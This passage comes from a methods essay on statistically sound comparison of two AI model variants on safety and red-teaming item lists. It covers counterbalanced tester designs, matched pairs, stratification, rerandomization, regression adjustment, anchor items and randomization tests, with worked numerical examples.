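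Author labels had no significant effect in the scope-check family or in the third family, where a user asks for something beyond their own permissions. The researchers explain that the right answer in those families does not depend on who wrote a document. That is probably correct, but the significance tests add little support, because in 15 of the 20 comparisons five or fewer scenarios changed, which is too few for a significant result. The small counts are better evidence, because they limit the observed change to at most 11 points in each of those 15 comparisons.

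Giving both variants the same scenarios does not remove the noise between repeated runs. Siu and colleagues ran each scenario once per set-up. When they repeated the benchmark five times on five open-weight models, a single run differed from the five-run mean by an average of 3.0 points.

Their results also involve dozens of separate tests, some of which could be significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false positive 19% of the time. He recommends first testing whether any of the models differ, using a repeated-measures analysis of variance that treats each question as a block to account for differences in difficulty. He recommends testing individual pairs, with a correction for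 multiple tests, only if the first test is significant.

He then applied the method to six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Taking the shared questions into account raised the overall test statistic from 2.90 to 4.45 and lowered the p-value from 0.013 to about 0.0005. Pairing reduced the variance of a typical comparison by about a third, but five of the 15 comparisons between models were significant with or without it, and only three of those remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The models came from three developers, and variants of a single model should benefit more from pairing.

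### Testers who cannot meet an item twice

Human red-teamers remember what worked, but two groups of them can still give every item to both variants without any tester using an item twice. The team divides the items into two sets. Group 1 attacks variant A with set 1 and variant B with set 2, while group 2 attacks A with set 2 and B with set 1.

Suppose set 1 is 6 points harder than set 2. Group 1's difference A − B is then 6 points too high and group 2's is 6 points too low, so their average is correct. Differences in skill between the groups also cancel, because each group attacks both variants.

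If everyone attacks A first, however, B faces testers who have had practice. Reversing the order for half of the testers requires four groups.

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with set 1 | B with set 2 |
| 2 | A with set 2 | B with set 1 |
| 3 | B with set 1 | A with set 2 |
| 4 | B with set 2 | A with set 1 |

Psychologists and linguists use more elaborate versions of this design. In *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, each participant rated 120 target sentences and saw each one in only one of four conditions. Across participants, every sentence appeared equally often in each condition. The researchers also balanced which condition followed which, and mixed in 252 other sentences. Their scheme requires the number of participants to be a multiple of 24, and few red-teaming projects could recruit that many.

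With few testers, differences in expertise can look like a difference between variants. Suppose group 1 is one person who is very good at cybercrime attacks, and set 1 contains most of the cybercrime items. That person attacks A with those items, so A looks weaker. The swap does not correct for this because the other group has no matching advantage on set 2. The team should spread topics evenly over the two sets and assign testers to groups at random. It should calculate its error bar from the variation between testers, since 50 items attacked by one person are not 50 independent tests of a variant.

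Reversing the order cancels the effect of practice only if testers learn as much from A as from B. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) warns that unequal carry-over can bias the estimate even in a properly balanced design. Suppose fresh testers succeed on 30% of items against A and 10% against B. Those who start with A discover an attack that raises their success against B to 20%, while those who start with B learn nothing that helps against A. Averaged over both orders, the success rates are 30% against A and 15% against B, so the measured gap is 15 points instead of the true 20.

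Using only the first sessions would give the right gap between the variants, because nobody has practised yet, but it would compare different people and discard half of the data. Medical researchers face the same trade-off in crossover trials, where each patient receives both treatments in turn. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) finds that a crossover trial still has more power than one with separate groups when carry-over is moderate, though the advantage is smaller. Trials often leave time between treatments so that the first can wear off. A break of a few days may relieve a tester's fatigue, but it won't make them forget an attack that worked.

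### Agents that remember, and judges that compare

Agents with persistent memory can have the same problem as human testers. An item that plants false instructions in an agent's memory may change its behaviour on every later item. If the team cannot restore the memory between items, it should give each variant its own copy of the starting memory and run both through the list in the same order. Neither variant learns from the other's run, but the result may hold only for that order. One successful early attack could make B fail the next 30 items, and McNemar's test would wrongly treat those 30 failures as independent. Repeating the list in several random orders shows how much the order matters, and the team can then treat each complete pass as one observation.

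A judge that sees both responses to an item side by side may also mark one by contrast with the other, so a mildly harmful answer can look safe next to a dangerous one. Marking the responses separately, in random order and without the variants' names, avoids this. Alternating the variants during the run is also sensible, because a provider may update the model or its filters between separate runs.

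## Methods for matching items before they are assigned

A red-teamer who works alone and remembers every successful attack cannot fairly test two variants on the same item, so the team has to split its items between the variants. If it knows each item's topic and difficulty score, it can group similar items first, then assign the items in each group to variants at random.

### Why matching reduces the error

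Suppose two items form a pair, and a coin toss sends one to variant A and the other to variant B. If item 1 goes to A, the pair adds *p*₁A − *p*₂B to A's expected failures minus B's. If item 2 goes to A, it adds *p*₂A − *p*₁B. The average of these two results is correct, and the toss moves the actual result away from it by half the difference between them:

½[(*p*₁A − *p*₂B) − (*p*₂A − *p*₁B)] = ½(*s*₁ − *s*₂),

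where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the items' failure rates summed over both variants. Each variant answers *N*/2 items, so the pair's error in the difference between failure rates is (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/*N*, with a plus or minus sign that depends on the coin. The tosses are independent, so the variances add up over the pairs:

item variance = Σ(*s*₁ − *s*₂)²/*N*².

This part of the variance comes from which items each variant receives. Response noise adds 4*w*/*N* as before, and matching does not reduce it.

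The ideal partner for an item therefore has the same sum, even if the two variants contribute to it differently. Suppose A fails item 1 80% of the time and B never does, while both variants fail item 2 40% of the time. Both sums are 0.8. Giving item 1 to A and item 2 to B adds 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the reverse adds 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, so the toss doesn't affect the result. The best variable to match on is the item's average difficulty over the two variants, which is half the sum. *Balancing covariates in randomized experiments with the Gram–Schmidt Walk design* (Harshaw, Sävje and colleagues, 2019) shows that the error depends on this average under any design that gives every item an even chance of going to either variant.

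The earlier four-item list, with failure rates of 0%, 10%, 30% and 80% for both variants, allows three ways of pairing.

| Pairs | Gaps the coins can produce | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% with 10%, 30% with 80% | 20 or 30 points | 25 points |
| 0% with 30%, 10% with 80% | 20 or 50 points | 38 points |
| 0% with 80%, 10% with 30% | 30 or 50 points | 41 points |

A plain random split of this list is equivalent to picking one of the three pairings at random and then tossing the coins. The variance of the split is therefore the average of the three pairings' variances, which gives the standard deviation of 36 points found earlier. Pairing neighbours gives a smaller standard deviation, and the other two pairings give larger ones.

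*Optimality of Matched-Pair Designs in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Bai, 2022) proves that some matched-pair design is at least as good as every design that divides units into groups and treats half of each group. Any such grouped design is a random mixture of matched-pair designs, and a mixture cannot have a smaller error than the best design in it. The best matched-pair design sorts the units by the expected sum of their outcomes with and without treatment, given what the experimenter knows about them, and pairs neighbours. This holds at any sample size, even if the effect of treatment varies from unit to unit.

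Teams don't know the expected sums, but they only need to know their order. If both variants fail more often on the items that the base model fails more often, sorting items by the base model's failure rate gives the best pairs possible with this score.

The benefit depends on how well the score predicts *s*. Two randomly chosen items have an expected squared difference of 2Var(*s*), which over *N*/2 pairs gives the item variance of a random split, Var(*s*)/*N*. If the items in each pair have almost the same score, only the part of difficulty that the score misses still differs between them. That part has variance (1 − *R*²)Var(*s*), so

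item variance after good matching = (1 − *R*²)Var(*s*)/*N*.

In the running example, matching on a score with an *R*² of 0.6 reduces the item variance from 0.00342 to 0.00137. Adding response noise gives the standard deviation of 5.4 points found earlier, compared with 7.0 for a random split. An *R*² of 0.45, about what one base-model response per item might achieve, gives a standard deviation of 5.8 points. A perfect score would still leave 3.9 points, all from response noise.

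A matching score unrelated to item difficulty does little harm, because it effectively pairs items at random and so gives the same item variance on average as a random split. A score that systematically pairs easy items with hard ones increases the item variance, roughly doubling it in the extreme case.

Bai also simulated matching with data from ten economics trials. Pairing people or other units by their outcome value before treatment reduced the standard error by 10% on average, and by up to 34%, compared with the designs the researchers had used. Many trials already balance their groups on some variable, so the gain over a plain random split could well be larger.

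### Dividing topics and difficulty bands evenly

Stratification is the simplest method. The team sorts the items by topic, divides each topic into bands of similar difficulty, and randomly assigns half the items in each band to each variant. Rough difficulty ratings, such as easy, medium and hard, are enough. The only differences between items that can still affect the comparison are those within a band.

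If a score has a bell-shaped distribution, two equal-sized bands capture about 64% of its variance, three capture 79% and five capture 90%. If the score has an *R*² of 0.6, two bands therefore reduce the item variance by about 38% and five by 54%, compared with 60% for close pairs.

Safety scores are rarely bell-shaped, because a model may never fail most of the items. Suppose the model in the running example never fails 80 items and fails the other 20 three times in four. Two bands of 50 would put all the hard items in one band with 30 easy ones, and chance could still divide the hard items unevenly between the variants. Separating the bands where the scores jump would give bands of 80 and 20, and each variant would receive exactly ten hard items.

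Matching on topic labels alone often helps little. Topic explained about 4% of the variance of a single response in the plain requests of Maple and colleagues and about 18% in SafeClawBench, so dividing every topic evenly would reduce the standard deviation of an observed difference by roughly 2% and 9%, respectively. The main reason to divide topics evenly is to guard against effects of fine-tuning that the difficulty score misses. In the self-harm example, dividing the ten changed items 5 to 5 makes B look 5.5 points worse, which is the true difference.

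### Pairing items and tossing coins

Matched pairs apply the same idea with the smallest possible cells, two items each. Within each topic, the team sorts the items by score, pairs the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, and tosses a coin to assign the items in each pair. This requires a score fine enough to sort by. When many items share a score, the team can also match tied items on another feature, such as the format of the request, without making the pairs less similar in difficulty.

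Educational testing has used this method since at least 1950, when Harold Gulliksen's textbook *Theory of Mental Tests* described a way to divide a test into equivalent parts, which he called matched random subtests. As Sanders and Verschoor (1996) describe it in *Parallel Test Construction Using Classical Item Parameters*, the test constructor plots each item as a point, with the share of people who answer it correctly on the horizontal axis and the correlation between success on the item and the total score on the vertical axis. The constructor groups nearby points into pairs or triples, then randomly assigns one item from each group to each test.

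Pairing by eye gets difficult when the points don't fall into obvious couples, since the best partner for one item may also be the best partner for another. Van der Linden and Boekkooi-Timminga (1988), in *A zero-one programming approach to Gulliksen's matched random subtests method*, gave the task to a computer. Their program marks each possible pair as used (1) or unused (0), requires every item to belong to exactly one pair, and minimises the total distance within pairs. The distance between items *i* and *j* is

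√[(difference in difficulty)² + (difference in item-test correlation)²].

The second term makes sense for a test that has to measure people reliably, but it does not directly affect the error of a comparison between two variants, which depends only on *s*. Correlation with the total can still help when the difficulty score comes from a panel of models unlike the variants. Take two items with a difficulty of 1 on the ability scale and discriminations of 2 and 0.5. Both have an average failure rate of 50% over a panel of one weak model (ability 0) and one strong model (ability 2). But if both variants resemble the strong model, they fail the first item 12% of the time and the second 38% of the time. In that case, a team would do better to match items on their predicted failure rate at the variants' likely ability.

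Noisy scores also make pairs look closer than they are. The item statistics in an earlier report with the same title came from 5,418 test-takers, enough to prevent the program from exploiting chance errors in the estimates. A panel of 12 models is too small to prevent this, so a safety team that uses one may pair items that have identical scores but quite different true failure rates. In other words, its score has a low *R*².

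Near-duplicates make good pairs statistically, because two wordings of one request usually have similar failure rates. But pairing them defeats the purpose if the team is splitting the list because its tester remembers successful attacks. The tester would break variant A with one wording and then use the same attack on variant B with the other. The team can avoid this by keeping only one item from each set of near-duplicates, or by assigning each set to a single variant and pairing whole sets of similar size and difficulty.

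### Eight items from pairing to assignment

Suppose a list has four cybercrime items (C1 to C4) and four self-harm items (H1 to H4). Each item's difficulty score is the base model's failure rate on that item, and for this calculation both variants have the same rates.

| Item | Score | Item | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0% | H1 | 0% |
| C2 | 10% | H2 | 20% |
| C3 | 30% | H3 | 40% |
| C4 | 60% | H4 | 80% |

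When all eight items are split at random, the gap has a standard deviation of 20.4 points. Giving each variant two random items from each topic raises this slightly, to 21.6 points. The two topics have similar averages (25% and 35%), so balancing them removes almost none of the variation, and drawing from two lists of four is a little noisier than drawing from one list of eight. This extra noise is negligible on longer lists.

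Sorting all eight items by score, regardless of topic, gives the pairs C1–H1, C2–H2, C3–H3 and C4–H4, with differences of 0, 10, 10 and 20 points. Because *s* is twice the score here, the item variance is 4 × (0² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2²)/8² = 0.00375, and the standard deviation is only 6.1 points. But every pair contains one item from each topic, so one draw in eight gives all four cybercrime items to one variant and all four self-harm items to the other.

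Pairing within topics prevents this because each variant always receives two items from each topic. The pairs are C1–C2, C3–C4, H1–H2 and H3–H4, with differences of 10, 30, 20 and 40 points, and the standard deviation is 13.7 points. If the team expects fine-tuning to affect one topic in particular, these pairs are the safer choice, even though they are less similar.

Four coin tosses then decide the split. Suppose the harder item goes to A in the first and third pairs and to B in the other two. A receives C2, C3, H2 and H3, with a mean score of 25%. B receives C1, C4, H1 and H4, with a mean score of 35%. The topics are balanced, but B's items are harder by 10 points on average.

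The team can guard against this by deciding before the first toss to redraw until the two mean scores are within 5 points of each other. Six of the 16 possible results satisfy this rule, and over those six the standard deviation is 4.1 points. The first draw does not satisfy it. Suppose the second draw assigns the harder item to A in the first and fourth pairs and to B in the other two.

| Variant | Cybercrime | Self-harm | Mean score |
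|---|---|---|---|
| A | C2 (10%), C3 (30%) | H1 (0%), H4 (80%) | 30% |
| B | C1 (0%), C4 (60%) | H2 (20%), H3 (40%) | 30% |

This is the final assignment. In practice the true failure rates would differ from the scores, so some error would remain. No method gives both good balance and a useful test on eight items, and here the team has given up most of its randomness to get balance. A plain random split has 70 possible results, pairing reduces them to 16, and the redrawing rule leaves six. A randomization test compares the observed difference with those that the other possible splits would have given, so with six splits its two-sided p-value cannot be below 2/6 = 0.33.

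### Rerandomization

Redrawing also works without pairs. The statisticians Kari Lock Morgan and Donald Rubin laid out the procedure and its mathematics in a 2012 paper. In the version that Morgan and Rubin (2012) recommend, the team

1. collects the scores and topic labels,
2. writes down a rule for which splits are acceptable,
3. draws a random split,
4. checks it against the rule and redraws if it fails,
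5. runs the evaluation on the first acceptable split, and
6. analyses the results with a randomization test that uses only acceptable splits.

Their preferred rule sets a limit on the Mahalanobis distance between the two groups. For a single score, this distance is the difference between the two halves' means, divided by the standard deviation of that difference over all random splits, and squared. For several variables, it combines the differences and adjusts for correlations between the variables, so two nearly identical scores don't count twice.

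If *v* is the share of the original variance in score imbalance that remains after redrawing, rerandomization multiplies the item variance by

1 − (1 − *v*)*R*².

With one score and a rule that accepts the best-balanced 10% of splits, *v* is about 0.005. An *R*² of 0.6 then gives a factor of 0.40, almost the same as with close pairs. The formula assumes that the score's relation to difficulty is roughly linear and that the group means are close to normally distributed. Pairing depends less on linearity, because two items with nearly equal scores have similar expected difficulty even if the relation is not linear.

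To keep the comparison unbiased, the rule for accepting a split must treat the two variants alike, as before, and the groups should also be the same size. Morgan and Rubin show why group size matters with a three-unit example, adapted here to items. The items have scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the rule requires equal mean scores, so one variant must get the middle item and the other variant must get the remaining two. Suppose A always fails the first two items and never the third, while B always fails the third and never the first two. The true difference in failure rate is 33 percentage points, but both acceptable splits give 50.

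Stricter rules take more draws. Zhu and Liu (2021), in *Pair-switching rerandomization*, use a commonly recommended rate of one acceptable split in a thousand, so a randomization test that needs 1,000 acceptable splits takes about a million draws. A laptop can do this quickly for 100 items and a few variables, but it becomes slow with large lists or many repeated tests. Their alternative starts from a random split and swaps two items, one from each half, usually keeping a swap only if it improves the balance. It sometimes accepts a worse split to avoid getting stuck. In their simulations, this was 3 to 23 times faster than redrawing from scratch. Unlike the swaps the Lanarkshire teachers made by hand, these follow a fixed program that does not use results or favour a group, and that can be rerun in the analysis.

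When a list is very short, a strict rule for accepting splits leaves too few. Morgan and Rubin advise care when fewer than about 1,000 splits are acceptable. Twenty items have 184,756 equal splits, so a rule that accepts one in a thousand would leave only about 185. A list of 100 items has about 10²⁹ equal splits, so any reasonable rule would leave enough.

### Too many variables, odd topics and extra variants

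Teams can usually list many features to balance, such as topic, difficulty, language, prompt length and attack format. Ten topics, two languages and five difficulty bands already make 100 cells. If 100 items fell into those cells at random, about 43 would be left without a partner after pairing within cells.

Rerandomization degrades more gradually as variables are added. With ten variables, accepting the best 10% of splits leaves *v* at about 0.38, so variables with a combined *R*² of 0.6 reduce the item variance by only 37%. Accepting only the best 0.1% lowers *v* to 0.12 and raises the reduction to 53%. With a single difficulty score that has the same *R*², accepting the best 10% would reduce the variance by almost 60%. Morgan and Rubin recommend stratifying by the most important variables and rerandomizing to balance the rest.

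Pairing on many variables usually means minimising the total Mahalanobis distance within pairs. In Bai's simulations this often gave the most accurate estimates, but the remaining error was harder to estimate, and reported standard errors could be larger than with pairs based on one good variable. Matching in fours, by pairing the pairs and giving each variant two items from every four, was a good compromise, with lower actual error and smaller standard errors than pairing on the earlier outcome alone.

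For most safety lists, matching on a single prediction is probably better than matching on Mahalanobis distance. Bai's ideal matching variable is one number per unit, however many characteristics go into it. A team can use results from earlier models to predict each item's failure rate from its topic, format and base-model score, then pair items with similar predictions. Characteristics that don't predict failure then don't affect the pairing, whereas an ordinary Mahalanobis distance would give prompt length the same weight as the base model's failure rate. If fine-tuning may have changed how the model handles a topic, the team should balance that topic separately, because results from earlier models contain no evidence about the change.

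A topic with an odd number of items leaves one unpaired. If the total number of items is even, the number of leftover items is too, so the team can pair them by difficulty. A leftover cybercrime item might go with a leftover privacy item, and neither topic would be more than one item out of balance. If the total is odd, the simplest solution is to drop one item. Choosing it at random keeps the rest representative of the full list. Dropping the item with the worst match gives slightly better pairs, but the comparison no longer covers that item. The team should choose the method before it draws the split.

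With three or more variants, the team groups similar items, with as many items in each group as there are variants, and gives each variant one item from every group. Items in larger groups are less alike. Sanders and Verschoor show the effect with a simulated bank of 500 questions. Their two matched tests of 31 questions had mean scores of 18.70 and 18.69, while the means of their six tests of 43 questions ranged from 25.80 to 26.03. Those means are still very close, but their program could leave many of the 500 questions unused, while a team with 100 safety items has to use nearly all of them.

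Having fewer items per variant matters more than looser matching. If a team randomly divides the running example's 100 items among four equally safe variants, each variant gets 25, and the gap in difficulty between any two of them has a standard deviation of 8.5 points, compared with 6.0 for two variants with 50 items each. Matching multiplies the variance of the gap by 1 − *R*² in both cases, so it cannot make up for the smaller groups.

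### Letting an algorithm choose the split

A computer can also search directly for the most even split. *The Power of Optimization Over Randomization in Designing Experiments Involving Small Samples* (Bertsimas, Johnson and Kallus, 2015) proposes this for studies with few subjects, such as cancer experiments on mice. The program assigns subjects to groups so as to minimise the largest difference between any two groups in the mean and variance of measurements taken beforehand. The experimenter then randomises only which group gets which treatment.

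Bertsimas and colleagues found that randomly assigning mice to four groups of ten left an average difference of 0.66 standard deviations between the two most different groups. Their program reduced this to 0.0005 and took less than 20 seconds at that size. Each additional subject per group roughly halves the imbalance the program leaves.

Optimised groups balance the score more closely than matched pairs, but the extra balance does little to improve a comparison of variants. In simulations with two groups of 20, the average imbalance was 0.258 standard deviations for random assignment, 0.038 for matched pairs and about 0.000001 for optimised groups. If the score explains 60% of the variance in item difficulty (*R*² = 0.6), the imbalance that matched pairs leave in the score adds only about 1% of a random split's item variance, while the part of difficulty that the score misses adds 40%. A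 perfect split on the score would remove only the 1%.

Optimisation also carries a risk, which Harshaw and colleagues measured in a simulation based on 296 small businesses in Egypt. They balanced 13 characteristics and looked at outcomes that these characteristics predicted to different degrees. The table shows each design's typical error (root mean squared error) as a multiple of the error from a random split into equal halves.

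| Design | Hired a worker (*R*² = 0.065) | Profits (*R*² = 0.419) | Constructed bad case (*R*² below 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 1.01 | 0.76 | 1.08 |
| Rerandomization, best 0.001% of splits | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.24 |
| Gram–Schmidt walk, *φ* = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Gram–Schmidt walk, *φ* = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.22 |
| Bertsimas and colleagues | 1.22 | 0.20 | 2.72 |

For profits, the 1 − *R*² result predicts an error of √(1 − 0.419) = 0.76, which is what the matched pairs achieved. The optimised design did far better on profits and far worse on the other two outcomes. It allows only one split and its mirror image, so each of its figures is the error of a single split rather than an average over many, and much of its 0.20 on profits may be due to luck. Harshaw and colleagues built the last outcome to be bad for several designs at once, and calculate that the worst possible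 outcome for the optimised design would have given a mean squared error 296 times that of fully random assignment.

The Gram–Schmidt walk design lets the experimenter choose how much randomness to give up for balance. Every item starts at zero, halfway between variant A (+1) and variant B (−1). The algorithm picks one undecided item at random and calculates how the other undecided items would have to move to offset the imbalance from moving it towards A or B. It then moves them all together until at least one reaches +1 or −1 and is settled. Whether the picked item moves towards A or B is random, with probabilities that keep each item's overall chance of going to A at one half. The algorithm repeats these steps until every item is settled, which takes at most as many rounds as there are items.

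A parameter *φ* between 0 and 1 controls the compromise. At 1, the items go to the variants independently at random, and near 0, the algorithm prioritizes balance. Harshaw and colleagues suggest lower values when the experimenter has a strong predictor, such as an earlier measurement of the outcome, but warn against setting *φ* too low. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces their upper bound on the mean squared error by about 10% if the characteristics predict the outcome perfectly, but can make the bound ten times larger if they predict nothing. The basic version does not fix the size of the groups, so a team should use the version that does, as in the table. The design balances only linear functions of the scores.

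The walk is most useful for lists with several variables that predict failure. Harshaw and colleagues also suggest combining it with matched pairs. A team could pair items by difficulty within each topic, then use the walk instead of independent coin flips to choose which item of each pair goes to A, in order to balance prompt length or attack format across the whole list.

The optimised design leaves only two possible splits, too few for a useful randomization test. Bertsimas and colleagues instead use a test that repeatedly resamples the subjects and optimises again. They also argue that optimisation protects against manipulation, since anyone can rerun the program and check that the groups are the best ones, while nobody can verify that a split was drawn at random. This protection holds only once the scores and the objective are fixed, because a developer who can choose among several reasonable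 difficulty scores can run the program on each and keep the split that favours its variant. A random draw is just as verifiable if the score is chosen in advance and outsiders can check the seed.

Kallus later qualified the case for optimisation. In *On the Optimality of Randomization in Experimental Design* (2020), he stresses that the design with the smallest worst-case variance randomises more than just which group gets which treatment. He also shows how to search for the most precise design that still permits a randomisation test at a chosen significance level. In *Harmonizing Fully Optimal Designs with Classic Randomization in Fixed Trial Experiments* (2018), Kapelner, Krieger and colleagues likewise conclude that the best design lies between full randomisation and full optimisation. They advise experimenters to randomise until someone works out how to find that design.

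Matching items in pairs restricts the assignment but still leaves it random. With 100 items in 50 pairs, there are 2⁵⁰ possible assignments, about a thousand trillion, which is more than enough for a randomization test. Five pairs have only 32, so a two-sided randomization test cannot reach p < 0.05, just as McNemar's exact test cannot with five discordant items. A matched split therefore needs at least six pairs, or 12 items, to make p < 0.05 possible.

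## Analysing the results of a split

After running a split, the team can adjust the result for what it knew about the items beforehand. It also needs to calculate a p-value and confidence interval using methods that match how it assigned items to variants. On a benchmark of 100 items, either step can change the conclusion.

### Reweighting by topic or difficulty

Post-stratification compares the variants within groups of similar items, then averages the differences according to each group's share of the whole list. If group *h* contains *N*ₕ of the *N* items, and the variants fail shares *p*ₕA and *p*ₕB of the items they received from it, the estimated difference is

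Σ (*N*ₕ/*N*) × (*p*ₕA − *p*ₕB).

Suppose a random split of the running example gives A 12 of the 20 hard items and B the other 8, and the responses are as follows.

| Items | A's failures | B's failures | A − B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hard | 8 of 12 (66.7%) | 6 of 8 (75.0%) | −8.3 points | 0.2 |
| 80 easy | 1 of 38 (2.6%) | 1 of 42 (2.4%) | +0.3 points | 0.8 |
| All 100 | 9 of 50 (18%) | 7 of 50 (14%) | +4.0 points | |

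In the raw results, A looks 4 points worse. The reweighted difference is 0.2 × (−8.3) + 0.8 × 0.3, or about −1.4 points, so A looks slightly better. Both figures are well within the noise, but a team that picks the variant with the lower failure rate would switch to A after reweighting.

If both variants have a 75% chance of failing each hard item and never fail an easy one, the raw difference has a standard deviation of 7.1 points over all random splits. The reweighted difference has a standard deviation of 4.0 points when the hard items are divided 12 to 8, compared with 3.9 points when they are divided evenly. With a 16 to 4 division, it rises to 4.8 points because B's failure rate on hard items is estimated from only four of them.

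If a topic has four items in a list of 100, about 12% of random splits will give one variant none of them, and the formula then can't compare the variants on that topic. A list of 25 such topics would have about three of these gaps on average. The team can merge small topics, but it should decide how before it sees the results. It also has to classify items as hard or easy using information from before the test. If it called an item hard because a variant had just failed it, the adjustment would remove failures the team wanted to count.

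### Regression on a difficulty score

With a numerical difficulty score, the team can skip the groups and correct for the imbalance directly. Li and Ding (2019), in *Rerandomization and Regression Adjustment*, give the general form. For a single score it is

adjusted difference = (A's failure rate − B's failure rate) − *γ* × (A's mean score − B's mean score).

The slope *γ* converts a difference in score into an expected difference in failure rate. When the halves are equal in size, *γ* is the average of the slopes from separate regressions on A's items and B's items.

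Suppose A fails 20% of its items and B fails 14%, but the base model failed 19% of A's items and 11% of B's. The fitted slopes are 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B, so *γ* is 0.8. The adjusted difference is 6 − 0.8 × 8 = −0.4 points, so almost none of the apparent gap remains.

Subtracting the base model's failure rates directly is the same as setting *γ* to 1, which would give −2 points here. This usually corrects too much, because a noisy score exaggerates the differences between items. With one base-model response per item in the running example, even a variant identical to the base model would have a slope of only 0.71. Fitting the slope to the results avoids this overcorrection.

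Fisher's original method, the analysis of covariance, fits one common slope to both groups. As Li and Ding recount, David Freedman showed that this can be less precise than making no adjustment, and Winston Lin fixed the problem in 2013 by fitting separate slopes. The problem matters little when the groups are the same size, because the common slope is then close to the average of the separate ones and both methods give nearly the same answer. A team that gives one variant 80 items and the other 20 should use Lin's version.

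In a large sample, regression multiplies the item variance by 1 − *R*², as good matching does. The adjustment should include only information that existed before the comparison. If fine-tuning lengthened B's answers, and longer answers contain more unsafe material, adjusting for length would remove part of the real difference between the variants.

### Anchor items

A team without difficulty scores can give a few items to both variants and split the rest. Testing organisations do this when two groups of people sit different versions of an exam, and they call the shared questions anchor items. If one group does worse on the anchors, it is probably the weaker group. If the groups tie on the anchors but one scores lower on the remaining questions, its version was probably harder. Converting the scores from both versions to a single scale is called equating.

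Suppose 20 of 100 items are anchors and each variant also gets 40 items of its own. Both variants fail 2 of the 20 anchors, A fails 8 of its other 40 items, and B fails 4. Overall, A fails 16.7% of its items and B fails 10%. The tie on the anchors suggests that A's own items were harder.

Twenty items are too few to show that the variants are equally safe. If the items are treated as a sample from a wider population, the running example's values give a standard deviation of 6.8 points for the difference on the anchors and 8.0 points for the difference on the 80 split items. Weighting the two differences by their precision gives an estimated gap of 4.2 points with a standard deviation of 5.2.

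The 80 split items count towards this estimate only because the team assigned them at random. If the analysis instead estimates a separate difficulty for each split item from these results alone, those items add nothing to the comparison, because any failure could be due to a harder item.

Twenty anchors alone compare the variants about as precisely as a random split of all 100 items (a standard deviation of 6.8 points against 7.1). The combined design takes 120 responses, and using the same 120 on 60 shared items would reduce the standard deviation to 3.9 points. A team that can share more items should therefore do so, and anchors make sense when only a few items can go to both variants. For example, a lone red-teamer could use fixed-prompt items as anchors, because they leave no successful attack to remember.

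The anchors also need the same mix of topics as the rest of the list. In the earlier self-harm example, fine-tuning made B worse only on the ten self-harm items. If none of those items is an anchor, the variants tie on the anchors, and equating treats B's extra failures as the result of harder items and removes a real difference.

### Whether a balanced draw still helps

*Does Rerandomization Help Beyond Covariate Adjustment?* (Ribeiro Junior and Branson, 2025) reviews the theory on whether balancing the halves beforehand is still useful when regression can correct an imbalance afterwards. When a team balances strictly on some variables and makes no adjustment, its estimate behaves in large samples like the regression-adjusted estimate from a plain random split with the same variables. If the team adjusts for every variable it balanced, the balancing adds no further precision. It can still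 add some if the analysis leaves out a balanced variable.

These are large-sample results, and on a short list the team has to estimate its slopes from few failures. An error in a slope matters in proportion to the imbalance it multiplies, so a bad slope does little harm when the halves are already balanced. For normally distributed variables with a linear relation to failure and one common slope each, standard regression theory says that estimating *p* slopes after a plain random split raises the variance by a share of about

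*p*/(*N* − *p* − 3).

A difficulty score and labels for ten topics make ten variables, because the baseline topic doesn't need its own variable. The figures in the table are approximate because topic labels are not normally distributed. The last column assumes that the team redraws the split until it is among the best-balanced 1%. With ten variables, this leaves about 21% of the original variance in imbalance.

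| Items in the list | Added variance, difficulty score only | Added variance, ten variables | Added variance, ten variables after redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 27% | 6% |
| 100 | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |

Adjusting for a single score after the split gives nearly all the benefit of balancing on it beforehand, even with 50 items. With ten topics as well as a score, balancing first is clearly worthwhile at 50 items, modestly worthwhile at 100, and makes little difference at 200.

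Ribeiro Junior and Branson simulated experiments with ten variables and 100 to 10,000 units, so their results do not cover experiments of 50. With linear adjustment, they found no gain from redrawing, even at 100 units. This does not contradict the table, because the expected gain at that size is about 8% of the variance and each of their variance ratios, based on 1,000 draws per design, is uncertain by about 6%. They did find a clear gain at the smaller sizes when the outcome depended linearly on the variables and they adjusted with a random forest, a more flexible machine-learning method.

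Balancing also brings the raw and adjusted estimates closer together, a benefit that does not fade in large samples. Under the same 1% rule with ten variables, the mean squared gap between them falls to about 21% of its value under a plain random split. This makes it harder for an analyst who can choose among many sets of variables to adjust for to find one that favours a particular variant. According to a result they review, strict balancing on all available variables prevents such a search from raising the false positive rate in large samples. For a published safety claim, this may be a better reason to balance than precision.

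### Tests that redraw only permitted splits

A randomization test starts from the hypothesis that each item would have received the same response from either variant. The team keeps the responses fixed, reassigns the items many times by the original procedure, and recalculates the difference between the variants each time. If *c* of *D* reassignments give a difference at least as large in absolute value as the observed one, the p-value is (1 + *c*)/(1 + *D*). The team can use the adjusted difference instead of the raw one if it repeats the adjustment for every reassignment.

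As with rerandomization, the redraws must follow the same restrictions as the original draw. The team reshuffles items only within each topic or difficulty band after a stratified split, and swaps items only within each pair after matching.

Suppose a team matches 100 items into 50 pairs and assigns one item from each pair to variant A and the other to variant B. A fails 14 items and B fails 6. Both variants fail their item in 4 pairs, only A fails in 10, and only B fails in 2. Swapping assignments within pairs gives a p-value of 0.039. With one response per item, this is McNemar's test applied to pairs of items. Reshuffling all 100 items freely gives 0.08, because it includes many splits that the matching ruled out, and those splits make large differences look more common than they are under matched assignment.

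Randomization tests stay valid on short lists of items, but large-sample confidence intervals may not. In Ribeiro Junior and Branson's simulations, the intervals for raw differences after rerandomization contained the true effect too rarely at the smaller sample sizes in some settings, and those for the linear adjustment contained it slightly too rarely at a sample size of 100.

### The cost of having few pairs

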